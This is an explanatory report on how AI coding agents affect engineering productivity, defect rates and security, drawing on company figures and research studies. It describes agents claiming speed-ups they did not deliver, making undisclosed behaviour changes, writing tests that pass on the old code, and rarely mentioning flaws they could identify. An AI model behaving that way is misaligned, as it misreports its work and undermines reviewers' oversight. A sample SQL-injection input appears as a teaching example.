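Anthropic has reported much larger gains among its own staff. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that pull requests merged per engineer per day rose 67% as its engineers took up Claude Code. The company concedes that pull requests are an incomplete measure but calls them a close proxy for shipping features and fixing bugs. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported a 50% productivity boost. The 67% figure compares two periods at a fast-growing company, and Anthropic gives no comparison group to separate Claude Code's effect from everything else that changed.

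The best-known figure came in June 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The article gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another, which probably makes little difference because output per engineer was flat until 2025. The word "typical" could mislead, because the eightfold figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, and a few people running many agents could account for much of it.

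Anthropic says that eight times the lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one obvious reason to inflate the count. In March 2026 it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown how badly developers can misjudge their own productivity gains.

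The size of a pull request can also change. By the last quarter of 2025, lines of code per person at Anthropic had reached 2.5 times the baseline. If the 67% increase in pull requests per person refers to roughly the same time and the same baseline, the average pull request had grown by about half. So Anthropic's engineers were probably not inflating the number of pull requests by splitting their work. Larger pull requests could mean that each one did more, or that Claude used more lines to do the same thing.

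Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have attempted. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not save four years of labour, because it would never have assigned someone to the job for that long. Measuring AI's output by the hours a person would have needed overstates the gain whenever the work was too low a priority to do by hand.

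Anthropic also found that human review had become a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. It introduced an automated Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change, but it doesn't report how much time people spent reviewing each change before and after. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how much of the increase in merged code came from faster writing and how much from lighter human review.

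### From lines of code to research output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if they merge eight times as much code. His note is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

Kwa starts from a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

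Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the quantity of code, N is the quantity of other work, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of M^β. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, so β = 0.5. With M = 8, research output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

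The result depends heavily on β. Kwa used one half because it was about the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the same formula would give 1.87.

Kwa's estimate of the overall gain depends much less on how easily more code can make up for less of the other work. If it can't do so easily, researchers would shift their time towards the other work, and coding would have to be about 23 times faster to produce eight times the code in the time left. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times would be enough. The estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across this range, partly by luck, because the formula is least sensitive to this assumption when code rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8.

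He then allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. He also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, which makes the estimate conservative in that respect. He concludes that coding agents alone have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central guess of about 2.5.

All of this assumes that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line before 2025. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate came from only ten developers. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as wordy, Kwa's rough central value, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in research falls to around 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because most of the code was already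 AI-written when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and he has not noticed newer models being much wordier.

Lines of code can also lose value for reasons other than wordiness. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, or a complete reworking of a statistical method for one sanity check. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time to maximize research progress, but he admits that some may be writing more code because it has become more fun.

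Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa has drawn too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold and the argument "falls apart". Under Kwa's simplest formula, that would mean about a 1.6-fold gain. Rush also worries about who counts as a contributor. Both rely on one public number, and Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by measuring how wordy its code has become and how much of it people use.

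Rush's argument is stronger on oversight. In Kwa's model, any increase in merged code counts as a productivity gain, even if it comes from dropping review. Kwa's estimate may still be about right for Anthropic, but the same method can't be used to show that removing a check made a team more productive.

Even if researchers' productivity really doubled, the pace of AI progress would not, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa uses a formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to calculate that a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' productivity would make research and development as a whole about 1.77 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress, even though its engineers were producing several times as much code.

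### Google DeepMind's conflicting accounts

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offers a more direct test because it has reported on both how much code AI writes and how fast its research is progressing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". "End-to-end" refers to the whole process of developing a model. Google said it was automating some individual steps in that process.

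By then AI was writing more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes that were mostly AI's work had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September. If writing code had been limiting Google's progress, a shift that large in five months should have visibly sped it up. The effect could be delayed, though, since code written in September may not affect a finished model until the following year.

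Seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression when he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models, between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

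The two accounts are partly compatible. AI can do a large part of the work while the overall pace stays the same, especially if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of how much AI had added, and the run of releases is weak evidence. The four models are variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth. Counting them has the same problem as counting pull requests, because a company can release one generation of a model as one product or as four.

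The October finding therefore better indicates how fast Google's research was moving. About 88% of Google's code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, according to The News International. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), quotes the safety report as saying that people still had to review changes before submission. Another company could match Google's share of AI-written code and still have no evidence that it can do without human reviewers.

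## Counting the defects that appear after merging

A pull request counts toward throughput on the day it merges, before anyone knows whether it works. Suppose the agent's fix to the invoice page merges in March and corrects the dates for most customers. In April somebody notices that credit notes, which use the same function, now print the wrong month, and the agent opens a second pull request to repair them. When that merges, the team has two merged pull requests instead of the one it would have had if the first fix had been right.

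Researchers can find out how often merged changes cause bugs by working backwards from the fixes. Version control records which commit last wrote each line, so they can trace the lines changed by a bug fix to the commits that wrote them. The standard version of this method is SZZ, named after the initials of its three inventors. It has well-known limitations. If the original author forgot to handle blank dates, the fix only adds lines, so there is no old line to trace. If somebody re-indented the faulty line before it was fixed, SZZ identifies the re-indenting commit as the cause. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) cites an evaluation of the SZZ tool used in the study. Only 39% of the changes the tool flagged had caused the bug, and it found 67% of the changes that had.

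Researchers can also track each new line forward until someone changes it, or find later pull requests that edit the same file and read the two changes side by side. These methods take more effort but involve less guesswork.

### Bug fixes to agent-written lines

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code merged between May 2025 and May 2026 in 182 open-source projects where both people and agents contributed regularly. For each line, they recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted it, when, and for what purpose. A program sorted the commits by purpose, using the files they changed and the wording of their messages, and a language model handled the unclear cases. One of the researchers also labelled 100 commits by hand, and these labels agreed almost perfectly with the automatic ones.

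Xia and Miller report hazard ratios. Here, a hazard ratio is the rate at which later commits change agent-written lines, divided by the rate for human-written lines in the same project and file type. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.49 means agent-written lines change at a 49% higher rate.

| Reason for the later change | Hazard ratio, agent to human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
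| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

Agent lines needed more correction but fewer changes of other kinds, such as reformatting and adjustments for a new release, so total maintenance did not differ clearly. A company that measured only how much of its agents' code survives would therefore miss the extra corrections.

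The size of the gap is uncertain, since the interval for corrections runs from 5% to 112%. The gap is modest in absolute terms. By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines per thousand. The gap matters more when agents also increase the amount of code. At these rates, a team that switched from writing 100,000 lines by hand to merging 200,000 lines from agents would have 8,000 corrected lines instead of 2,700.

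A correction means that someone found a fault and fixed it, so a higher correction rate could partly reflect more diligent repair. Agents make small fixes easy, and they made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines. But people made the rest, and their workload appears to have grown. When the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a human commit in the next month was a correction were about 9% higher. Some projects may have adopted agents when they had many bugs to fix, which would produce the same pattern.

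Xia and Miller also ran static analysis, which inspects code for likely faults without running it. Agents' commits introduced 14% more security warnings per line of source code than people's commits, and 51% more of the most severe kind. Agents also brought in 10% more outside packages with known vulnerabilities, and 15% more with serious ones. These estimates are much more precise than those for bug fixes. For instance, the interval for severe warnings is 33% to 70%. However, some of the warnings will be false alarms.

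*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found the opposite in slightly older code. A search for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code, matched 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was far above the agents' average, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also much larger, which gave each one more chances to contain a match. Kraishan's patterns were cruder than the rules Xia and Miller used, so their newer study is probably the better guide, but the disagreement is a reason not to generalize either result to all AI code.

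### Projects that merge without review

The gap between agent and human code varied widely between projects, and Xia and Miller tried to explain why. For 177 of the projects, they calculated how many times faster agent lines changed than human lines. They compared this ratio with six characteristics of the project, including the share of its merged pull requests that had received no code review. Only that share had a statistically significant effect. The ratio was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review.

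Of all the results in these studies, this one comes closest to addressing whether review can safely be removed, but it is easy to overstate. The interval around the 6% estimate runs from almost zero to about 12%. The ratio also counts every later change to a line, including new features and cleanup, and the main results showed that total changes are a poor measure of the number of faults. Projects that merge without review may simply rewrite their code more often.

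Testing six unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% threshold gives about a one in four chance of at least one "significant" result by luck. Xia and Miller picked these six after exploring a longer list, which raises the chance further. Together the six explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

Xia and Miller see a wider pattern in which weaker safeguards, including weak testing, are associated with more maintenance. Their own estimate for testing seems to show the opposite, since projects that changed more test files had, if anything, a higher ratio, though this could easily be chance. The result on review is therefore a reason to be careful, but it doesn't measure how many faults reviewers prevent.

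### Fixes within 30 days

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) matched merged pull requests from five agents and from people, all in popular open-source projects, with later pull requests that repaired them. A later pull request was a candidate repair if it merged in the same project within 30 days, was labelled as a fix, and edited at least one of the same files.

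Of the agents' merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had one that repaired a fault in the original change. Two of the researchers read 50 pairs of merges and later fixes to judge which fixes repaired such a fault, and they agreed on 45. A language model then judged the remaining 4,700 or so pairs. When one of the researchers checked a sample of the model's decisions, 90% of the fixes it had accepted were genuine. A company that counts any later fix to the same file as a defect could overstate its defect rate about fivefold.

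Over the same months, 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of people's merges needed a verified fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimated that, within the same project, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within the first week, so a company could learn something useful within a month of changing its rules. It would miss defects that take longer to appear, since bug fixes in Xia and Miller's data kept accumulating over the full 180 days.

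The same agent that wrote the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%. The extra faults therefore take less human effort to repair, but somebody may still have had to notice the problem, describe it to the agent and check the result. Repairs also add to the throughput count, but at these rates they add only about four merges per hundred, which is too few to explain a large productivity gain alone.

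Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also looked for warning signs at the time of merging. Within a project, an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. One with ten times as many review comments and similar entries had 2.4 times the odds. This is presumably because difficult changes attract more discussion and also go wrong more often, not because reviewers cause bugs. A company that found more defects in its heavily reviewed changes than in its lightly reviewed ones could easily make the mistake of concluding that review achieves nothing.

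The agent pull requests in this study date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the comparison with people stops in June 2025. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have closed. Xia and Miller's data run almost a year later and still show a similar gap, which suggests it didn't close quickly. But they pooled the whole year's data, so we can't tell from their figure whether agents were doing better by the end of it.

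Better agents also don't guarantee fewer faults per change, because people give them harder work and watch them less closely. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* (2026) reports that engineers at the software company stopped supervising every step after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The number of people using Claude Code barely changed between January and March, but monthly sessions per person rose from 21 to 70.

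### Two studies that found little difference

Kraishan counted reverts within 90 days of merging. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were indistinguishable from the human rate. Code from each of the five agents needed no more follow-up commits per changed line than people's code.

These revert rates are probably too high for everyone. Kraishan searched the later commits to each pull request's most-changed file for messages that read like reverts, but some of those commits may have undone a different change to the same file. Pull requests that touch files that change often would then seem to be reverted more often than they were.

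Agents can also rank differently on reverts than on follow-up fixes. Codex had a much lower revert rate than Devin in Kraishan's study, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found more verified fixes after Codex's merges (5.5%) than after Devin's (3.7%). Both studies used AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and covered roughly the same months. This may be because Codex's users tended to patch faults while Devin's users tended to undo the whole change.

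Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used SZZ to compare 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and took equal numbers of both kinds from each. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to be the source of a later bug in all four quarters, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was still tiny.

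The paper concludes that agents' contributions are not associated with a higher risk of defects, which is too strong given SZZ's accuracy. If most of the changes that SZZ flags did not cause the bugs, and these errors are equally common for people and agents, the two groups will look similar even when one causes noticeably more bugs. The share of agents' pull requests linked to a bug fell over time. Agents or their users might have improved, but there was also less time to find bugs in the later pull requests.

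The two studies that traced faults more carefully, by following lines of code and by checking each fix, both found that the fault rate for agents was about one and a half times the rate for people. That is the best available estimate for the agents of 2025 and early 2026, although both intervals come close to including no difference. At that ratio, a company whose output doubles should expect most of its extra faults to come from the extra volume rather than from agents being somewhat worse than people.

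### Faults that nobody had reported

All of these counts depend on somebody noticing the fault. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for faults directly by re-running 30 merged pull requests in which agents claimed to have made software faster or less wasteful. They ran the code before and after each change, 12 times at each of three task sizes.

Only 18 of the 30 changes met the study's criterion for delivering the improvement. Another three helped, but by less than the agent had claimed. Six made no meaningful difference, and three made the software slower. A useless optimisation may never show up in a count of later fixes, because it doesn't break anything.

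More serious problems appeared in 14 of the 30 changes, which altered what the software did in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave a different answer on inputs it was supposed to handle. One change caused a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, to let blocked clients through once more than 1,024 clients were active. Another sped up a search but made it miss some entries, depending on the order they were added in. The project later found and fixed that defect, but until then any study that counted fixes would have recorded the change as a success.

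The agents' tests gave little protection. Qi and colleagues could run the tests on the old code for 28 changes, and for 17 of them the tests passed there too, so passing them was not evidence of an improvement. In another pull request from the same research, an agent added a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for a task the old code finished in about 0.041 milliseconds, so the software could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

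Merging was not a reliable sign of quality either. Across a larger set of 1,262 performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found no association between acceptance and whether a change included tests or measurements. Acceptance depended much more on how often the project had merged earlier agent pull requests. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of these fixes, and projects that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

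Qi and colleagues chose 30 changes that were easy to run in isolation rather than a random sample. This favours small optimisations whose benefits easily disappear, so the failure rate may be higher than it is for performance fixes in general. They also didn't re-run any human-written changes, and people make exaggerated claims about speed too. The pull requests date from October 2025 or earlier. Still, the study is good evidence that counts of later fixes miss a lot, at least for this kind of work.

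### Honeycomb's incidents

Honeycomb makes tools for monitoring software. In August 2025 its founders asked all staff to aim to double their productivity within a year. Merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026, and overall throughput rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level.

Incidents at Honeycomb also rose, from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, though throughput was roughly level between those last two quarters. Their average was 42.5 incidents, compared with about 46 if incidents had risen in proportion to merges.

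Incidents per merge were almost a third below the old rate in the first quarter and about 15% above it in the second. With so few incidents, either difference could be partly chance, and a company that judges a new rule on a single quarter could be badly misled in either direction, even by accurate figures.

Honeycomb concludes that it is shipping more changes at about the same rate of failure. That is a reasonable reading, and quite a good result for a team growing its output so fast. But the number of incidents nearly tripled, and the company acknowledges that this strained the teams who handled them. It reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits precautions such as limited access rights and switches that turn new features off. It gives no figures for how severe the incidents were, so outsiders can't check whether they became milder.

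Honeycomb acknowledges that it can't isolate the effect of AI, because it also hired engineers, invested in its internal tools and moved people to new projects during the same period. More importantly for decisions about oversight, it didn't let AI approve any pull requests, so its experience shows what happened when output rose and human approval stayed in place. A company that raised its output by dropping human approval would face the same growth in volume, plus whatever faults its reviewers had been stopping.

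### Hidden AI use and unequal tasks

To compare agents' code with people's, researchers need to know which is which, and often they can't tell. One of Honeycomb's heaviest users of Claude Code had no commits marked as AI-assisted, because they had turned off the line that names Claude as a co-author. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents and found about 850,000 commits made with Claude Code in data up to October 2025. Searching for the agent's own account, the method most adoption studies rely on, would have found only 3.3% of them.

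Hidden AI use usually makes agent and human code look more alike. Suppose bug fixes change 4% of agent lines and 2% of human lines, a ratio of 2. If agents wrote 30% of the code labeled human, the measured human rate would be 2.6%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5. The true gap in Xia and Miller's study may therefore be larger than 49%, as they point out. The problem gets worse as more people use AI, and there may soon be very little purely human code left to compare.

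The studies may also disagree partly because they cover different agents. Khosravani and Mockus found that Codex is common in pull request records but almost absent from commit records, and that the reverse is true of Claude Code. Claude Code wrote only 130 of the 6,774 merged agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues collected. Xia and Miller identified agents from names and signatures on commits, so they may have counted much of Codex's work as human.

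Even with perfect labels, comparisons between people and agents would be biased because they don't do the same work. At Intercom, a customer-service software company that lets AI approve some of its code changes, engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to server code and 5.39% of human-written ones, according to figures quoted by Honeycomb. These rates don't show that the AI was ten times as reliable. As Honeycomb notes, if the easy changes go to AI, people are left with the hard ones, and their revert rate rises even if they work as well as before. Xia and Miller removed some of this bias by comparing code within the same project and type of file, but two changes to the same file can still differ enormously in difficulty. Only assigning tasks at random would solve the problem, and none of these studies did that.

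Apart from Honeycomb's and Intercom's figures, all the evidence here comes from public open-source projects, most of them fairly popular. Four of the open-source studies took their pull requests from AIDev, so they are less independent than they look. Volunteers may leave a known bug unfixed for months, while a company with paying customers would fix it the same day. Companies may also have better tests, or staff who know the code better. These differences could make the gap between agents and people either larger or smaller.

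Studies that compare agents with people can't show how many more faults agents' code would contain if a company removed a check, however well they trace the faults. A company can find out by running an experiment in which only the oversight rule differs. It can use the same methods to follow its agents' changes for several months and count the verified fixes, reverts and incidents under each rule.

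## Checking for security flaws that tests and merge counts do not show

Suppose the agent that fixed the invoice page now adds a search box, so that staff can find a customer's invoices by name. Its code inserts whatever the user types into a database query:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '...'`

If the user types Smith, the database returns Smith's invoices. If the user types `x' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database treats the rest as part of the query. Since 1 always equals 1, every row matches, and the page lists every customer's invoices. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the query is written in. It targets the finished code, unlike prompt injection, which targets the agent while it works. Developers usually prevent it by sending the typed text separately from the query, so the database never treats it as an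 instruction.

Tests that search for Smith or for a customer who doesn't exist pass with or without this defence. Unless somebody writes a test with hostile input, the vulnerable version can pass, be merged and count towards the week's pull requests. The flaw may also never appear in a count of later bug fixes, because the search works for everyone who uses it as intended.

### Early studies of AI assistants

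*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) tested GitHub Copilot by having it complete code in situations that invited known kinds of security mistake. About 40% of the completions were vulnerable. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that a 2023 replication found the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) studied people rather than the tool alone, giving them security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. That overconfidence should worry a company that lets developers decide which AI-written changes need a second reader.

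In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues (2022) compared programmers writing C with and without suggestions from an early OpenAI model and found little difference in security. Those with suggestions introduced at most about 10% more security bugs.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pearce and colleagues chose risky situations and didn't have people write the same code, so their 40% doesn't measure how often ordinary suggestions are flawed or how the assistant compares with human programmers. The two user studies had comparison groups but used different tasks. Security was central to Perry's tasks, so bad advice from the assistant could do a lot of damage. The other study used C, where the typical dangerous mistakes involve memory. People make many of those without help, so an assistant probably had less room to make things worse.

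In all of these studies, the AI only made suggestions. An agent writes the whole change, and sometimes nobody reads it, so researchers have more recently tested finished code by attacking it.

### Benchmarks that attack the finished code

BaxBench, published in 2025, has models write 28 small web applications in each of 14 programming frameworks. It checks that each application works and then attacks it with prepared exploits. A successful exploit proves that the code is vulnerable, but code that withstands these exploits may still be open to other attacks.

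*AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) shows how much a model's security score depends on the exploits used to test its code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, wrote working code for 81% of BaxBench's tasks, and code that also withstood the experts' exploits for 60%. New exploits written by AI models for the same applications flagged more than twice as many solutions as insecure, and a manual audit found only one unsound exploit among 71. On 40 new applications, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 83% for working code but only 36% for code that was also secure.

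Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from repaired vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects. For each one, they took the version of the project from before the repair and deleted the faulty feature. An agent then had to write the feature again from a description that didn't mention the security risk. They ran the project's ordinary tests on the result, then security tests based on those that came with the repair.

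On 186 of these tasks, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code 57% of the time, but its code was both working and secure only 11.8% of the time. So 79% of its working features were vulnerable. In one task, it wrote a password check for the web framework Django that returned immediately if the password was missing or unusable. The code was functionally correct, but an attacker could time the responses to discover which usernames existed.

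Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a person once wrote insecurely, so the human originals would all have failed the security tests. The results therefore don't show that agents are worse than people at security. This selection also means that 79% isn't an estimate of how much agent-written code is vulnerable in general, since much of that code has nothing to do with passwords or untrusted input.

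The benchmark is more useful for comparing models on the same tasks. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends it to 200 tasks but leaves a few with unfair security tests out of the scores. Endor sells security tools for coding agents, so it benefits when agents look insecure, but its scoring is fairly strict and excludes solutions that an agent copied from the project's history or remembered from training. The table shows its results for several Claude models running in Claude Code, including the September scores from *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026).

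| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is vulnerable | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% | 43% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did almost as well as Fable 5.1. Its code worked in 82.1% of cases and was also secure in 34.1%. This is a large improvement on the models of early 2026. But if a company had merged every change from Fable 5.1 that passed its functional tests, 57% of those changes would still have contained a vulnerability.

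If Endor had counted remembered solutions, Opus 5 would have beaten Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3%. A remembered fix makes the code secure, but remembering fixes is unlikely to help with a company's private code, which the model wasn't trained on.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) uses the same run to estimate the cost of checking. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches for $672. Of these, 67 were secure, but nobody could tell which without examining all 156. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, human review would cost about $7,800. Endor has an interest in making human review look expensive, and the half hour is an assumption, but even at five minutes each, review would cost about twice as much as the agent. That gives companies a reason to skip it, though doing so in this case would have let through 89 vulnerable patches.

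### Missing rules and security reminders

SusVibes covers only Python. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages. Most came from public projects, but security experts based 35 on flaws in their own companies' code. Each vulnerability had three tasks: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and was secure in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest security score.

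The agents did best on memory errors, producing working and secure code in 34% of attempts. Preventing these errors takes local checks that careful code includes anyway. The agents did worst where security depended on a rule that nobody had stated, succeeding in 2.4% of attempts when the server had to refuse to contact certain addresses and in 0.7% when it had to withhold certain data. The developer who requested the invoice search might know that sales staff shouldn't see bank details, but an agent can't infer that from the request if the rule isn't written down anywhere. More capable agents may write fewer careless bugs without getting much better at enforcing unstated rules.

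The agents' own testing didn't reliably help either. Kimi K3 rebuilt a file-import service, wrote 33 checks for it, and passed all 14 of the benchmark's functional tests. It failed all four security tests because its method of reading uploaded files let the uploader choose which Java classes the program loaded. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used the safe method.

Asking for secure code helps. When Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working code. Two of the other three models they retested improved by more than 15 percentage points. A company should include such a reminder, but more than half of the tasks still ended in failure, and the agents rarely worked out which data to withhold. Endor's agents also had instructions to follow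 security best practices, so the scores in the table already include any benefit from a reminder.

More detailed security instructions may lead an agent to produce fewer working solutions. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent received specific security requirements for BaxBench tasks. The share of its working solutions that resisted every exploit rose from 70% to 83% in one framework and from 75% to 84% in another. But fewer solutions worked, so the number that were both correct and secure fell from 16 to 15 in the first framework and from 18 to 16 in the second. These differences are small enough to be chance. Even so, a company that reported only the security of its working code would have announced an improvement without having more solutions that were both correct and secure.

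### Copying flaws from existing code

In experiments by Wu, Ge and colleagues, agents rebuilding a large part of a project were at least as likely to write secure code as agents filling in a single function. One possible reason is that the code around missing code leads agents to repeat the original mistake. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea directly.

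Researchers removed security-critical code from 20 places in five real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. For each place, they prepared one version of the project in which similar code elsewhere was safe and another in which it contained the kind of flaw they were testing for. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the safe version and 42% of the time in the flawed one. The average drop across five models was 35 percentage points. Warning the agents not to copy bugs reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it.

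The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents built web applications next to others that they didn't need to use. Insecure neighbours reduced the share of correct and secure applications by an average of 3.4 points, compared with no neighbours. Sun and colleagues had also edited the C and C++ projects to create a strong contrast, and most real projects probably fall between the two versions. Still, the experiment suggests that a missed flaw can make later code worse. If the invoice search merges without its defence, an agent that later adds a search to the orders page may copy the flaw. Sun and colleagues tested only one such step, so they don't know how quickly flaws would spread in practice.

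When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 70% of cases on average. But they seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in 11.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Companies can therefore add a useful check by asking this question. The experiment did not measure false alarms, however, because Sun and colleagues asked only agents that had written vulnerable code.

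These benchmarks show that functional tests are a poor substitute for a security check. None of them includes a human reviewer, so they don't show how many of the flaws a person would have caught.

### Evidence from real projects

In a real project, somebody has to find the flaw first, whereas researchers using a benchmark already know where it is likely to be. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) uses keywords and then manual checks to find security-related pull requests by agents, and studies how often agents make such changes and how people review them. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (2026) searches 33,078 agent pull requests in 2,807 popular projects for references to vulnerabilities.

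Both methods can show how teams handle a change when somebody mentions security, but they would miss the invoice search, whose pull request would probably have a title such as "Add customer search". A small number of security discussions is therefore no evidence that agents introduce few vulnerabilities. The 33,078 pull requests also date from August 2025 or earlier, and only 459 of them came from Claude Code, so they are weak evidence of how companies use agents now.

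Xia and Miller used static analysis, which can examine every change, whether or not anybody mentions security. But a warning only identifies a suspicious pattern, which an attacker may be unable to exploit.

Security companies publish many of the figures on AI-written code that appear in the press. Veracode, which sells code scanning, tests models on a fixed set of 80 coding tasks. Its *October GenAI Report* (2025) gives security pass rates of 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5, and mostly 50% to 59% for models from Anthropic, Google and others. These rates depend on which tasks Veracode chose, so they do not show that almost half of all code from the lower-scoring models is vulnerable. Veracode also gains customers when people worry about AI-written code. The pass rates measure only security, and a program that does nothing would usually pass a security test. Benchmarks such as SusVibes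 therefore give credit only for secure code that also works.

### When the rate falls and the total rises

A company can measure security flaws per line, per pull request or in total, and the three can move in different directions. Suppose a team starts using agents and compares the quarters before and after:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged | 1,000 | 2,500 |
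| Lines of code added | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| New security flaws | 20 | 40 |
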